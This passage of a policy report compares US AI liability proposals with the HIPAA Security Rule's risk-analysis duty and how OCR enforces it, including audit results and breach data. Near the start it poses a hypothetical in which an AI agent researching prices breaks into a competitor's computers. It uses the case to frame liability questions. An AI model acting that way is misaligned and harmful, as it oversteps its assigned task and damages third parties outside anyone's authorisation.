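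U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The draft concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft as making developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

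Contracts protect third parties least. Suppose a retailer uses Birch's agent to research prices, and the agent breaks into a competitor's computers. The competitor has no agreement with Birch, and it may struggle to show that either Birch or the retailer was careless. The main US hacking law might not help, because it requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

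Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower solution to the same problem, a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Stanciuc says developers' liability would depend on whether they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. That test is closer to negligence than to the CLAIM Act's standard, so evidence of how Birch had tested and restricted its agent would matter a great deal.

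Other proposals are based on existing kinds of tort liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the *AI LEAD Act* would apply product liability law to AI systems and let federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue developers. This would settle whether software counts as a product, a question Ramakrishnan found open in state courts.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, goes further in its model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would treat frontier AI as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting. According to its findings, reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger, and a catastrophe could do more harm than any victim could absorb or insure against. Harm on that scale could also exceed what the developer can pay, which is a weakness in the bill.

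Bills that ignore how careful a developer was have one clear advantage over process duties. They leave little room for symbolic compliance, because no document reduces what Birch owes its injured user. Birch therefore gains from an assessment only if it helps prevent injuries. But these bills do nothing about Alder until someone gets hurt and sues.

### A federal duty of care

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build is the best way to guarantee safety. Existing law probably cannot do this. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents address how careful AI developers must be, or how to divide responsibility between a developer and the business using its model.

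The administration has also made demands that resemble process duties. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed an incident involving its models, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Eastland notes that the task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

Senate negotiators have discussed a more formal duty. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported on September 14 that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. If asked, a developer would have to justify its precautions even if there had been no accident or lawsuit. The negotiators were Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman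 Ted Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, the top Democrat in the talks.

The proposed duty would apply to the most advanced models and to catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could also stop the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For a company racing to release a model, the threat of a blocked release could be a much stronger incentive than a $1 million fine.

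Nobody had published a text by then, and Rozen could not establish what would qualify as "reasonable". That definition would largely determine whether the duty required more of Alder than SB 53 does. If the commerce secretary accepted any well-documented process, Alder could comply with a better-written report. If auditors tested the model and compared Alder's precautions with those of other developers, Alder might have to change what it does. OCR and the FTC have had to decide what similarly open standards for data security require in practice.

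The Senate proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks, so it could replace parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its prospects looked poor in September, when President Trump said existing powers were adequate. Congress has also been divided over duties of care in child safety. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a Senate bill would require platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that increase children's engagement, but the House passed its own bill without that requirement.

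A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, addresses the problem of modest promises more directly. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released it on June 4, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could set minimum quality standards. If those standards were demanding enough, Alder might no longer be able to comply by promising only the testing it considered appropriate. But the draft would also override states' own AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

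Voluntary commitments have moved faster than either proposal. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors might check, are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

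The accord calls for an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not, but because it is voluntary, it gives the government no new penalty for companies that fall short. The table compares the accord with the main laws and proposals.

| Law or proposal | Duty | Trigger for liability | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Harm needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Publish and follow a framework; report on models and incidents | Missing document, false statement, unreported incident or broken framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No |
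| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms; undergo audits | Breach of the duties | Attorney general | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | Harm or an imminent threat, for these penalties |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Breach of the duties | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
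| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models (enforceable since August 2026) | Evaluate models; mitigate risks; report incidents; secure models | Intentional or negligent breach | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
| A5607 (New Jersey, in committee) | Ensure that chatbots injure no user; follow data and content rules | Injury, or a broken rule | Users, and the state for civil penalties | Actual damages and legal costs; $5,000 per rule violation | Yes for damages, no for civil penalties |
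| CLAIM Act (House discussion draft) | Answer for harm that AI agents cause | Harm, even with reasonable care | Injured people | Damages | Yes |
| Senate duty of care (under negotiation in September 2026) | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophe, and prove it on request | Not yet defined | Commerce secretary, with court challenges to blocked releases | No published figure; government could block a release | No |
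| White House accord (voluntary) | Form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 | None | None | None | No |

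## What does the HIPAA Security Rule require, and how is it enforced?

The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, doctors and health insurers to carry out a risk analysis and reduce the risks they find. Since 2013 it has also applied to their "business associates", such as billing firms and software vendors that handle patient data for them. OCR can penalise any of them even if there has been no breach, but in practice it usually starts investigating after something has gone wrong.

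### The text of the rule

The rule gives organisations a general duty to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic health data against threats they can reasonably anticipate. Availability matters because ransomware can lock a hospital out of its own records. An organisation may use any safeguards that are "reasonable and appropriate" given its size and technology, the cost, and how likely and serious the risks are. A clinic with three doctors therefore has the same duty as a large hospital but need not buy the same equipment.

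Section 164.308(a)(1), available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets two more specific duties. The first is the risk analysis. The second is risk management, which requires security measures that reduce the risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. Alder found a $20 million precaution, filed its report and changed nothing. A hospital that did the same would break the risk-management duty unless it could argue that the remaining risk was already reasonable.

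The rule also labels particular measures "required" or "addressable". Unique user logins and a data backup plan are required, so every organisation must have them. Encryption is addressable, so an organisation must decide whether it is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances and, if so, adopt it. If not, the organisation must write down why and adopt an equivalent alternative where that would be reasonable.

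Organisations must put their security policies and assessments in writing, keep them for six years and update them when necessary. An investigator can therefore ask for a risk analysis, and an organisation that cannot produce one has little defence.

### A risk analysis at a small clinic

HHS's *Guidance on Risk Analysis* describes the steps an analysis should include but doesn't require a particular method. Suppose a clinic called Hazel, with three doctors and 4,000 patients, wants to comply.

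Hazel first lists every place where it keeps, receives or sends patient data. The list includes a records system hosted by a vendor, the front-desk computers, a laptop that one doctor takes home, an ultrasound machine that stores images, and a billing server that nobody has used for two years but that still holds patient files. If Hazel had overlooked the server, its analysis would not be thorough, however carefully it treated everything else.

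For each item, Hazel then identifies what could go wrong, which weakness would allow it, and what protection already exists. It scores the likelihood and the impact from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores. The rule does not require numbers, so Hazel could use "high", "medium" and "low" instead.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake email tricks someone into giving away a password to the records system | 3 | 3 | 9 | Require a second proof of identity at login within two weeks |
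| A thief takes the unencrypted laptop | 2 | 3 | 6 | Encrypt it this week |
| A hacker breaks into the old billing server | 2 | 3 | 6 | Move the files Hazel must keep and wipe the server this month |
| An intruder copies images from the ultrasound machine | 1 | 2 | 2 | Lock the room and move the images to the records system every night |

The ultrasound machine's software cannot encrypt images, so Hazel records that fact and uses a lock instead. Hazel could not give the same reason for leaving the laptop unencrypted, because the laptop came with encryption software at no extra cost. Hazel assigns each task to a named person, keeps evidence that they did it, and repeats the analysis when its systems change.

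A less careful clinic might just fill in a checklist confirming that it has antivirus software and a privacy policy. That would probably fail the "accurate and thorough" test, because the checklist would not show where the clinic's data is or what threatens it. Investigators would find it harder to catch a clinic that goes through all the steps but gives every risk a low score. If Hazel had scored the fake email 1 for likelihood, the clinic could have justified doing very little, and an investigator might have struggled to prove the score wrong before an attack happened.

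### From a breach report to a penalty

An organisation must notify HHS within 60 days of discovering a breach that affects 500 or more people, and OCR investigates every breach of that size. Complaints can also start an investigation. In 2018, a patient of BayCare Health System complained that a stranger had photographs of her printed medical records and a video of someone scrolling through them on a screen. According to Medical Laboratory Observer's *$800,000 HIPAA settlement* (2025), OCR traced the access to a login belonging to a former employee of a doctor's practice that shared BayCare's records system. BayCare settled for $800,000 in 2025. According to National Law Review, OCR's allegations included failing to take reasonable steps to reduce known risks, so the case was partly about risk management.

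Most investigations end without a payment, often because OCR gives advice or the organisation fixes the problem. In more serious cases, OCR usually negotiates a settlement in which the organisation pays and accepts a corrective action plan, typically without admitting liability. If the two sides cannot agree, OCR can impose a civil penalty. HHS lists a $240,000 penalty against Providence Medical Institute in October 2024, after a ransomware investigation. An organisation can challenge a penalty before an administrative law judge, then a departmental appeals board, and finally a federal appeals court.

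Civil penalties depend on how much the organisation was at fault. HHS adjusts the amounts for inflation, and the table shows those it set in August 2024. The annual limits apply to repeated violations of the same provision. Since 2019, OCR has used lower annual limits for the first three levels of fault, and these apply even where the penalty for a single violation could otherwise be higher.

| Level of fault | Penalty per violation | Annual limit OCR applies |
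|---|---|---|
| The organisation did not know of the violation and could not reasonably have known | $141 to $71,162 | About $36,000 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,424 to $71,162 | About $142,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,232 to $71,162 | About $356,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $71,162 to $2,134,831 | $2,134,831 |

OCR can count each day of a continuing violation separately, so the total often depends on the annual limit. It can also penalize violations going back six years. At these rates, a hospital that lacked a risk analysis for all six years could owe up to about $850,000 for that failure if it had reasonable cause, or up to nearly $13 million if it knew about the duty and ignored it.

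Patients receive none of the money from HIPAA penalties and settlements. A 2009 law required HHS, within three years, to write a rule for sharing that money with people harmed by violations. HHS now plans to propose that rule in November 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026).

### The Risk Analysis Initiative

OCR began an enforcement drive called the Risk Analysis Initiative in late 2024, and it has continued under the Trump administration, as Healthcare Innovation's *In Breach Settlements, OCR Continues to Call Out Weak Risk Analyses* reports. In the first case, in October 2024, an Oklahoma ambulance authority paid $90,000. In the tenth, in August 2025, the accounting firm BST & Co. paid $175,000. In the fourteenth, which HHS (2026) announced in June, a company's employee health plan paid $450,000, according to Nixon Peabody's *Health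 plan settlement marks OCR's 20th ransomware enforcement action* (2026).

HHS's latest official count of Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions is 14, but OCR penalises failed risk analyses more often than that. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions* counts 16 settlements between January and August 2025 that featured one. OCR then announced none for six months. HHS found a failed risk analysis in all four ransomware settlements it announced on one day in April 2026, but the initiative's official count rose only from 12 to 13. Even the larger number is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of organisations the rule covers.

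A case from July 2026 shows how slowly the process can move. OSF Healthcare System, which has providers in Illinois and Michigan, discovered in April 2021 that ransomware had infected its files. The attacker had also copied information about 53,907 people, including diagnoses, prescriptions and financial account details. OSF reported the breach to HHS in October 2021, months after the deadline. OCR then opened an investigation.

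HHS announced the result on July 29, 2026, more than five years after the attack. OCR had found that OSF potentially failed to conduct an accurate and thorough risk analysis, disclosed patients' data without permission, and notified the patients and HHS too late. OSF paid $552,250 and accepted a corrective action plan that OCR will monitor for two years. OSF must conduct a proper risk analysis, then write and carry out a plan to reduce the risks it finds, both of which the Security Rule has required since 2005.

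Other corrective plans require more paperwork. JD Supra's *HIPAA Business Associate Settles with HHS OCR Following Alleged PHI Breach* describes the plan for MMG Fusion, a software company and the initiative's twelfth case. MMG must send HHS its risk analysis, revise its policies for HHS to approve, train its staff and file annual reports. OCR can check most of this without visiting the company or testing its systems. This makes monitoring easier, but OCR could approve all of MMG's documents without learning whether an attacker could still break into its systems.

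### Does OCR punish the missing analysis or the breach?

A missing risk analysis is enough by itself to violate the rule. It was the only violation HHS announced in two of the four April settlements, those with Regional Women's Health Group and Consociate. The settlement payments bear little relation to the number of people affected.

| Organisation | Breach first reported | Settlement announced | People affected | Payment | Payment per person |
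|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Imaging | May 2020 | April 2026 | 244,813 | $375,000 | $1.53 |
| Regional Women's Health Group | December 2020 | April 2026 | 37,989 | $320,000 | $8.42 |
| Star Group's health plan | October 2021 | April 2026 | 9,316 | $245,000 | $26.30 |
| OSF Healthcare System | October 2021 | July 2026 | 53,907 | $552,250 | $10.24 |
| Consociate | November 2021 | April 2026 | 136,539 | $225,000 | $1.65 |

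However, OCR investigated all five organisations because they had reported an attack. OCR will probably never investigate an organisation that skips its risk analysis and is never hacked. Harm can also affect the size of the penalty, since OCR's rules require it to consider how many people a violation affected and how it harmed them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proper analysis would cost Hazel $10,000 a year and that Hazel has a 3% yearly chance of a large breach. If OCR collected $225,000 after one in 20 such breaches, Hazel's expected payment for having no analysis would be about $340 a year, which would give it almost no reason to spend the $10,000. Hazel might still do the analysis to avoid lawsuits, lost patients and days without its records, but those harms also depend on a breach.

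OCR therefore enforces a process duty largely in response to breach reports, which gives up much of the advantage of being able to act before harm occurs. It could recover some of that advantage by auditing organisations that have reported no breaches, but it has done so only occasionally.

Lawsuits can also cost a hospital far more than an OCR settlement does. In February 2023, hackers attacked Lehigh Valley Health Network, a Pennsylvania hospital system, and stole sensitive clinical photographs of patients. When the network did not pay the ransom quickly enough, the hackers began posting the photographs online. Patients sued and settled for $65 million in 2024. OCR settled with the network on October 29, 2026, for $800,000, about an eightieth as much. Among other failures, OCR found that the network had not done a risk analysis, had not regularly reviewed system activity, and had given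 notification late.

Fisher (2026) calls $800,000 relatively light given how bad the harm was and how much the network could afford, and wonders whether OCR thought the patients' settlement had already cost the network enough. OCR's settlement documents do not explain how it chose the amount, so other hospitals cannot easily estimate what skipping a risk analysis might cost them. The leaked photographs made the patients' lawsuit unusually strong, so most breaches would not produce such a large gap between the two settlements. Still, patient lawsuits may give a hospital more reason to spend on security than OCR penalties do.

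### M.D. Anderson's unencrypted devices

The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center had the documents many of these organisations lacked. Its written policies had required encryption since 2006, and its own risk analyses had identified unencrypted devices as a high risk. But it did not begin encrypting devices across the organisation until 2011, and progress was slow. In 2012, a thief took an unencrypted laptop from an employee's home, and a trainee lost an unencrypted USB drive. A visiting researcher lost another in 2013. Together, the three devices held data on nearly 35,000 people.

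HHS imposed a penalty of $4,348,000 on the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, of which $1,348,000 was for failing to encrypt and $3 million was for disclosing patients' data. An administrative law judge and the appeals board upheld the penalty, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out all of it in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021).

The court's first reason was the wording of the encryption provision, which calls for "a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" health data. The court held that M.D. Anderson's policy, encryption tools and staff training were such a mechanism. The provision did not require the mechanism to work on every device. The court reasoned that HHS could have written a stricter rule but had not.

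The court also held that disclosure requires a deliberate act and a recipient outside the organisation, so losing data is not enough. HHS had not shown that anyone outside had received the data. The court further objected that HHS had not penalised other organisations that lost unencrypted devices in similar circumstances.

Finally, the penalty exceeded the legal limit. HHS had accepted that M.D. Anderson's violations had reasonable cause, and the law limited penalties for that level of fault to $100,000 a year for each provision, but HHS had applied a limit of $1.5 million. During the appeal, HHS conceded the mistake and asked the court to reduce the penalty to $450,000, but the court cancelled all of it.

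M.D. Anderson identified the danger in its risk analysis years before the losses but was slow to act on it. HHS based its case on the encryption and disclosure provisions rather than the duty to manage risk, so the court never decided whether leaving a known high risk in place for years would have breached that duty. A risk-management charge might have been stronger, although HHS would still have had to prove that the hospital's progress was unreasonably slow. Proving that a risk analysis is missing is much easier, which may partly explain why OCR relies on that finding so often.

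OCR still accuses organisations of impermissible disclosure after ransomware attacks, as it did with OSF. An attacker who copies files is at least a recipient outside the organisation, but a hospital could argue that it did not deliberately give the attacker anything. Because the organisations settled, no court had to decide whether they had disclosed the files.

### The 2025 proposal to name the safeguards

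In January 2025, HHS proposed to replace much of the rule's flexibility with specific requirements. Sidley's *Risk Analysis in the Crosshairs* (2026) lists several, including an inventory of technology, a map of where health data goes, encryption, a second proof of identity at login, and a yearly compliance audit. The risk analysis itself would have to meet more detailed standards. The proposal would also end the distinction between required and addressable measures, with limited exceptions, so Hazel could no longer decide for itself that a locked room was a good enough substitute for encrypting its ultrasound images.

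OCR gave three main reasons, according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026): a sharp rise in cyberattacks, major changes in healthcare technology, and the need for clearer rules to correct common misunderstandings and failures to comply. HHS also cited court decisions that affected its enforcement. The third reason is notable because OCR had enforced the flexible standard for years and evidently concluded that many organisations either did not understand it or did not meet it.

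The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. The EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health record software, says most of the industry agreed that the rule needed an update, but many objected to this proposal. OCR had estimated that a yearly compliance audit would take two hours. The association estimated that total compliance work would take a single software developer more than 12,700 hours. The association benefits from a high estimate, but two hours is implausibly low for auditing even a small hospital.

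Commenters also wanted requirements that varied with an organisation's size and risk, and more time to comply than the roughly eight months the proposal allowed. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a coalition of more than 100 healthcare organisations urged HHS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it was burdensome and conflicted with the administration's deregulation policy.

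Some of the proposed requirements would still leave organisations unsure how to comply. Encryption would have to match "prevailing cryptographic standards", and passwords would have to follow current recommendations from an "authoritative source". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) criticises the proposal for not naming the standards or the source. Naming them would make it clear what hospitals had to do, but HHS might then have to amend the rule whenever the technology changed. The Security Rule has changed little since 2003, so those amendments could take a long time.

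HHS had planned to finish the new rule in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027. It now classes the rule as a "long-term action". LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, explains that agencies use this label for rules on which they expect to take no action within 12 months. Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk the most. Troutman Pepper Locke also thinks a substantially revised rule is the most likely result. Encryption remains addressable in the meantime.

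## Did the HIPAA duties make health data safer?

Most of the organisations that OCR audited on security had no adequate risk analysis, more than a decade after the Security Rule first required one. A poor breach record is therefore weak evidence about whether risk analysis works. Researchers disagree about the effect of HIPAA's duties, partly because they measured different things.

### What organisations sent to the auditors

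A 2009 law requires HHS to audit organisations periodically for compliance with HIPAA. In 2016 and 2017, HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) audited 166 "covered entities" (the healthcare providers, health plans and data clearinghouses that HIPAA has regulated from the start) and 41 business associates. It published the results in its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). OCR chose the organisations at random within categories such as hospitals and pharmacies, so the audits are a better guide to ordinary practice than its enforcement cases, most of which begin with a breach.

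OCR checked risk analysis and risk management at 63 of the covered entities, also chosen at random, and at all 41 business associates. Each organisation had ten business days to upload its current and past risk analyses, its policies, and evidence that it followed them. OCR then rated it on each duty from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt). A 2 meant substantial compliance, a 3 meant an inadequate attempt, and a 4 meant negligible effort, such as copying policies from an association's template.

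| Rating | Risk analysis: covered entities | Risk analysis: business associates | Risk management: covered entities | Risk management: business associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 0% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| 3 | 32% | 39% | 24% | 20% |
| 4 | 33% | 29% | 45% | 51% |
| 5 (worst) | 21% | 15% | 25% | 17% |

Only nine of the 63 covered entities had an adequate risk analysis, meaning a rating of 1 or 2. The sample is small, so the true share could be closer to a quarter, but it is very unlikely to be near half.

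The results for risk management were worse, with only four of the 63 rated adequate. Many organisations could not connect their security plans to their risks because they had never properly identified those risks. Others had identified risks but not acted on them. Some, much like M.D. Anderson, had planned to encrypt their data but never did or took too long.

Some organisations sent documents that had nothing to do with security risks, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage, a document about pharmacy fraud, and a page for employees to sign a code of conduct. Others sent template manuals with no sign that anyone had adapted or used them. Healthcare providers often sent records of a security vendor's work, but no risk analysis to explain why that work was needed.

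Some of this apparent symbolic compliance was probably confusion. Some organisations thought that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule. Many relied on outside firms for their risk analysis, and those firms often failed to meet the requirements too. Others sent an analysis that covered only data in certified record systems, because they had prepared it for a federal programme promoting electronic health records. Hazel, the hypothetical clinic, could have satisfied that programme without looking at its ultrasound machine or forgotten billing server.

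The ratings may understate how much work organisations had done. Of the 56 that responded to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misinterpreted the law or the request for documents. But the auditors did not test any systems, so they could also have missed poor security at organisations with good paperwork.

One small provider's risk analysis was inadequate in 2010, much improved in 2013, and comprehensive and detailed by 2015. OCR does not explain what prompted the change or whether the provider became harder to hack, but the case suggests that a small organisation can do a thorough risk analysis. Another organisation had an appropriate risk-management plan in 2013 but never updated it.

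Organisations did better on some of HIPAA's other duties. About 65% of the covered entities audited on breach notification earned the top rating for notifying patients on time, and 57% earned it for posting their privacy notice prominently on their website. These are simple tasks that outsiders can easily check. But only 2% earned the top rating for the content of that notice, even though OCR publishes a model they could have adapted.

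The audits also suggest why managers might neglect risk analysis. Of the 41 business associates, 34 had an inadequate analysis, but only nine reported ever having a breach. At least 25 therefore had an inadequate analysis and no known breach, so their managers had seen no harm from the inadequate analysis.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) was still finding similar problems in 2024. According to its *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, investigators often saw risk analyses that focused on administrative software and overlooked email servers, backups and older systems. Nearly all of these investigations followed a large breach, so they do not show how common the problem is among other organisations.

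### What OCR did about the failures

HHS's inspector general, who audits the department's own offices, concluded in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) that OCR had done little with its audit results. OCR found serious compliance problems at more than 70 organisations but opened follow-up reviews of only three, only one of which concerned the Security Rule. It neither required the organisations to fix the problems nor checked whether they had.

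The inspector general also criticised the audits for covering too little. They tested only eight of the 180 requirements in OCR's audit protocol. Two of the eight, risk analysis and risk management, came from the Security Rule. OCR chose them because its 2012 audits of 115 covered entities had found problems with both. None of the eight concerned physical safeguards, such as locks on server rooms, or technical ones, such as controls on who can log in. OCR had also planned a smaller number of comprehensive on-site audits but never carried them out.

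OCR's audits measured only whether organisations performed the duty, so they did not show whether risk analysis works. If OCR had also tested technical safeguards at the same organisations, it could have checked whether those with good analyses were better protected.

In its August 2024 reply, OCR agreed with three of the inspector general's four recommendations. It was willing to test some physical and technical safeguards if it received enough funding. But it refused to set standards for ensuring that organisations corrected problems promptly. OCR argued that the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead of accepting a corrective action plan, and that OCR has no power to seek a court order requiring a fix. It had asked Congress for that power. The inspector general answered that an organisation that pays a penalty must still comply with the rule.

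OCR also said that it designed the audits to be voluntary and to offer technical help, and that fewer organisations would take part if they risked a penalty. That may be true, but if organisations can decline an audit and rarely face consequences from it, OCR loses the advantage of penalising neglect before anyone gets hurt.

A lack of money was a large part of the problem. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2023, the complaints OCR received each year, including those about civil rights, rose from 11,426 to 46,401, and reports of large breaches rose from 2 to 721. The number of investigators fell from 130 to 91, so in 2023 there were about 510 new complaints and eight new large breaches for each investigator.

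OCR also has a very large number of organisations to oversee. *OCR Enforcement Activity*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, cites an OCR estimate of 822,600 covered entities and one million business associates. On those figures, the 207 audits of 2016 and 2017 reached about one organisation in 8,800.

OCR resumed auditing in December 2024 after a seven-year gap, according to TechTarget's *How to prepare for OCR's HIPAA audit program*. The new round covers 50 organisations and focuses on the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. OCR says on its web page *OCR's HIPAA Audit Program* that it will publish its findings when the audits are complete, but it had posted none by May 2026. It has also surveyed the organisations it audited in 2016 and 2017 about whether the audits improved their compliance. The answers will rely on memories of events at least seven years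 earlier.

### Why breach counts do not settle the question

OCR publishes a list of breaches that affect 500 or more people. It counted 656 that occurred in 2020, 609 in 2021, 626 in 2022, 732 in 2023 and 663 in 2024. Counts by report date differ somewhat, with 742 in 2024. Compliancy Group, which sells compliance services, cites a tally of 772 reported in 2025, a record, and gives a figure of 252 for the first four months of 2026, about the same pace.

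Recent breach figures can change a lot as late reports arrive. In February 2026, Healthcare Innovation's *2025 Healthcare Data Breach Report Highlights Decline and Emerging Trends* relayed early figures showing that breaches fell 4.3% in 2025 and affected at least 61.6 million people. But HHS had added no breaches to its list during a 43-day government shutdown. Once it caught up, the number of breaches in 2025 was a record high, and the number of people affected had more than doubled to about 138.5 million.

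The increase is much larger over a longer period. *Business Associates’ Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) counts 199 large breaches in 2010 and 741 in 2023. The increase alone does not show that HIPAA's duties failed.

One reason for the increase was a rise in attacks. OCR said in 2023 that large breaches involving hacking had risen by 239% in four years. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Health Care Data Breaches* (2025) attributes the higher rate of breaches to the spread of cybercrime. Over the same period, hospitals moved their records from paper to computer networks and gave more of those records to outside companies, so attackers could steal more data from more places.

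Organisations may also have become better at noticing and reporting breaches. Ignatovski points out that they detect hacking and ransomware more readily, and report them more consistently, than the loss or theft of a device. A rule that makes hospitals monitor their systems could therefore raise the number of reported breaches while making patients' data safer.

Policies unrelated to data security can also change breach counts. *Expanding risks* (2025) estimates that reported breaches were about 13% lower where states had expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. If a change in insurance coverage can shift the count that much, a simple before-and-after comparison is not a reliable test of a security rule.

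The kind of breach has changed even more than the number. Theft accounted for 135 of the 199 large breaches in 2010 but only 16 of the 663 in 2024, while hacking's share rose from 4% to 81%. The fall in theft may reflect real progress, since a thief who takes an encrypted laptop usually cannot read its data. It may also partly reflect the reporting rules, because organisations do not have to report the loss of properly encrypted data. Either way, the fall may not be due to HIPAA, because laptops increasingly came with encryption built in and hospitals moved their files from individual devices to central servers.

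Counting people instead of breaches creates a different problem, because a few enormous breaches dominate the total. Large breaches in 2024 affected about 243 million people, counting each person once per breach, and a single attack accounted for 192 million of these. In Ignatovski's data, the largest 1% of breaches account for more than half of everyone affected since 2009. A breach at one large vendor could therefore keep the national total high even if hundreds of hospitals improved their security.

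### Did extending the duties to vendors help?

The original Security Rule has applied to most covered entities since 2005, so there is no good way to compare organisations with and without the duty. HHS's list of breaches starts in October 2009, too late to compare breaches before and after the rule took effect.

The Omnibus Rule offers a partial substitute. In 2013 it extended the Security Rule to business associates, which had to comply by September 23 of that year. If the duties work, breaches at business associates should then have fallen relative to breaches elsewhere.

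Yaraghi and Gopal (2018) found that the HIPAA duties made health data safer. They estimated that the Omnibus Rule prevented 180 breaches, which could have affected nearly 18 million people. They analyzed breaches reported between October 2009 and August 2017 using an interrupted time-series analysis, which tests whether a trend changes when a policy begins. They also used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change in another group over the same period.

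That would be a large effect. Ignatovski counts 240 breaches involving business associates between 2014 and 2017, so the estimate implies that the rule prevented about two in five of the breaches that would otherwise have happened. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how many breaches would have happened without the rule, and Ignatovski's yearly counts show how much such estimates can change with that assumption.

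| Large breaches | 2010–2013 | 2014–2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a business associate | 198 | 240 | 42 (21%) |
| All others | 695 | 1,030 | 335 (48%) |

If, without the rule, breaches involving business associates would have grown by the same percentage as other breaches, the rule prevented about 50 breaches. If they would have grown by the same number as other breaches, it prevented about 290. Both calculations are much cruder than Yaraghi and Gopal's, but they fit the same data, and it is hard to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

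The comparison group is also imperfect, because the Omnibus Rule changed the notification standard for covered entities as well as business associates. That may have affected how many breaches both groups reported. The rule also made several changes at once, so even if it reduced breaches, the cause could have been the threat of penalties or stricter contracts with hospitals rather than the risk analyses that business associates now had to do.

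Ignatovski studied a longer period and reached a less favourable conclusion, that extending liability to business associates produced no detectable reduction in how often they were involved in large breaches. They were involved in 22.1% of large breaches in 2009–2013, 20.9% in 2014–2019 and 36.6% in 2020–2025. Ignatovski suggests that liability alone may not be enough to improve security. The share has continued to rise, reaching 43% in the first half of 2026, according to *Vendors caused most of June's biggest health data breaches* (Rosanes, 2026).

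However, a flat share after 2013 is compatible with some improvement. Hospitals were giving business associates more and more data, so if the risk for each record had stayed the same, the share of breaches involving them should have risen. Ignatovski acknowledges that the data cannot separate these effects and that breaches might have increased faster without the rule. The dataset also appears incomplete for recent years, with only 535 breaches reported in 2024 compared with OCR's 742, but that matters less for the comparison around 2013.

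Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu (2024), in *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act*, also found no significant effect (P = 0.50). They analysed 5,140 breaches reported between 2009 and January 2023, comparing states with health-privacy laws stricter than HIPAA with other states, before and after the Omnibus Rule.

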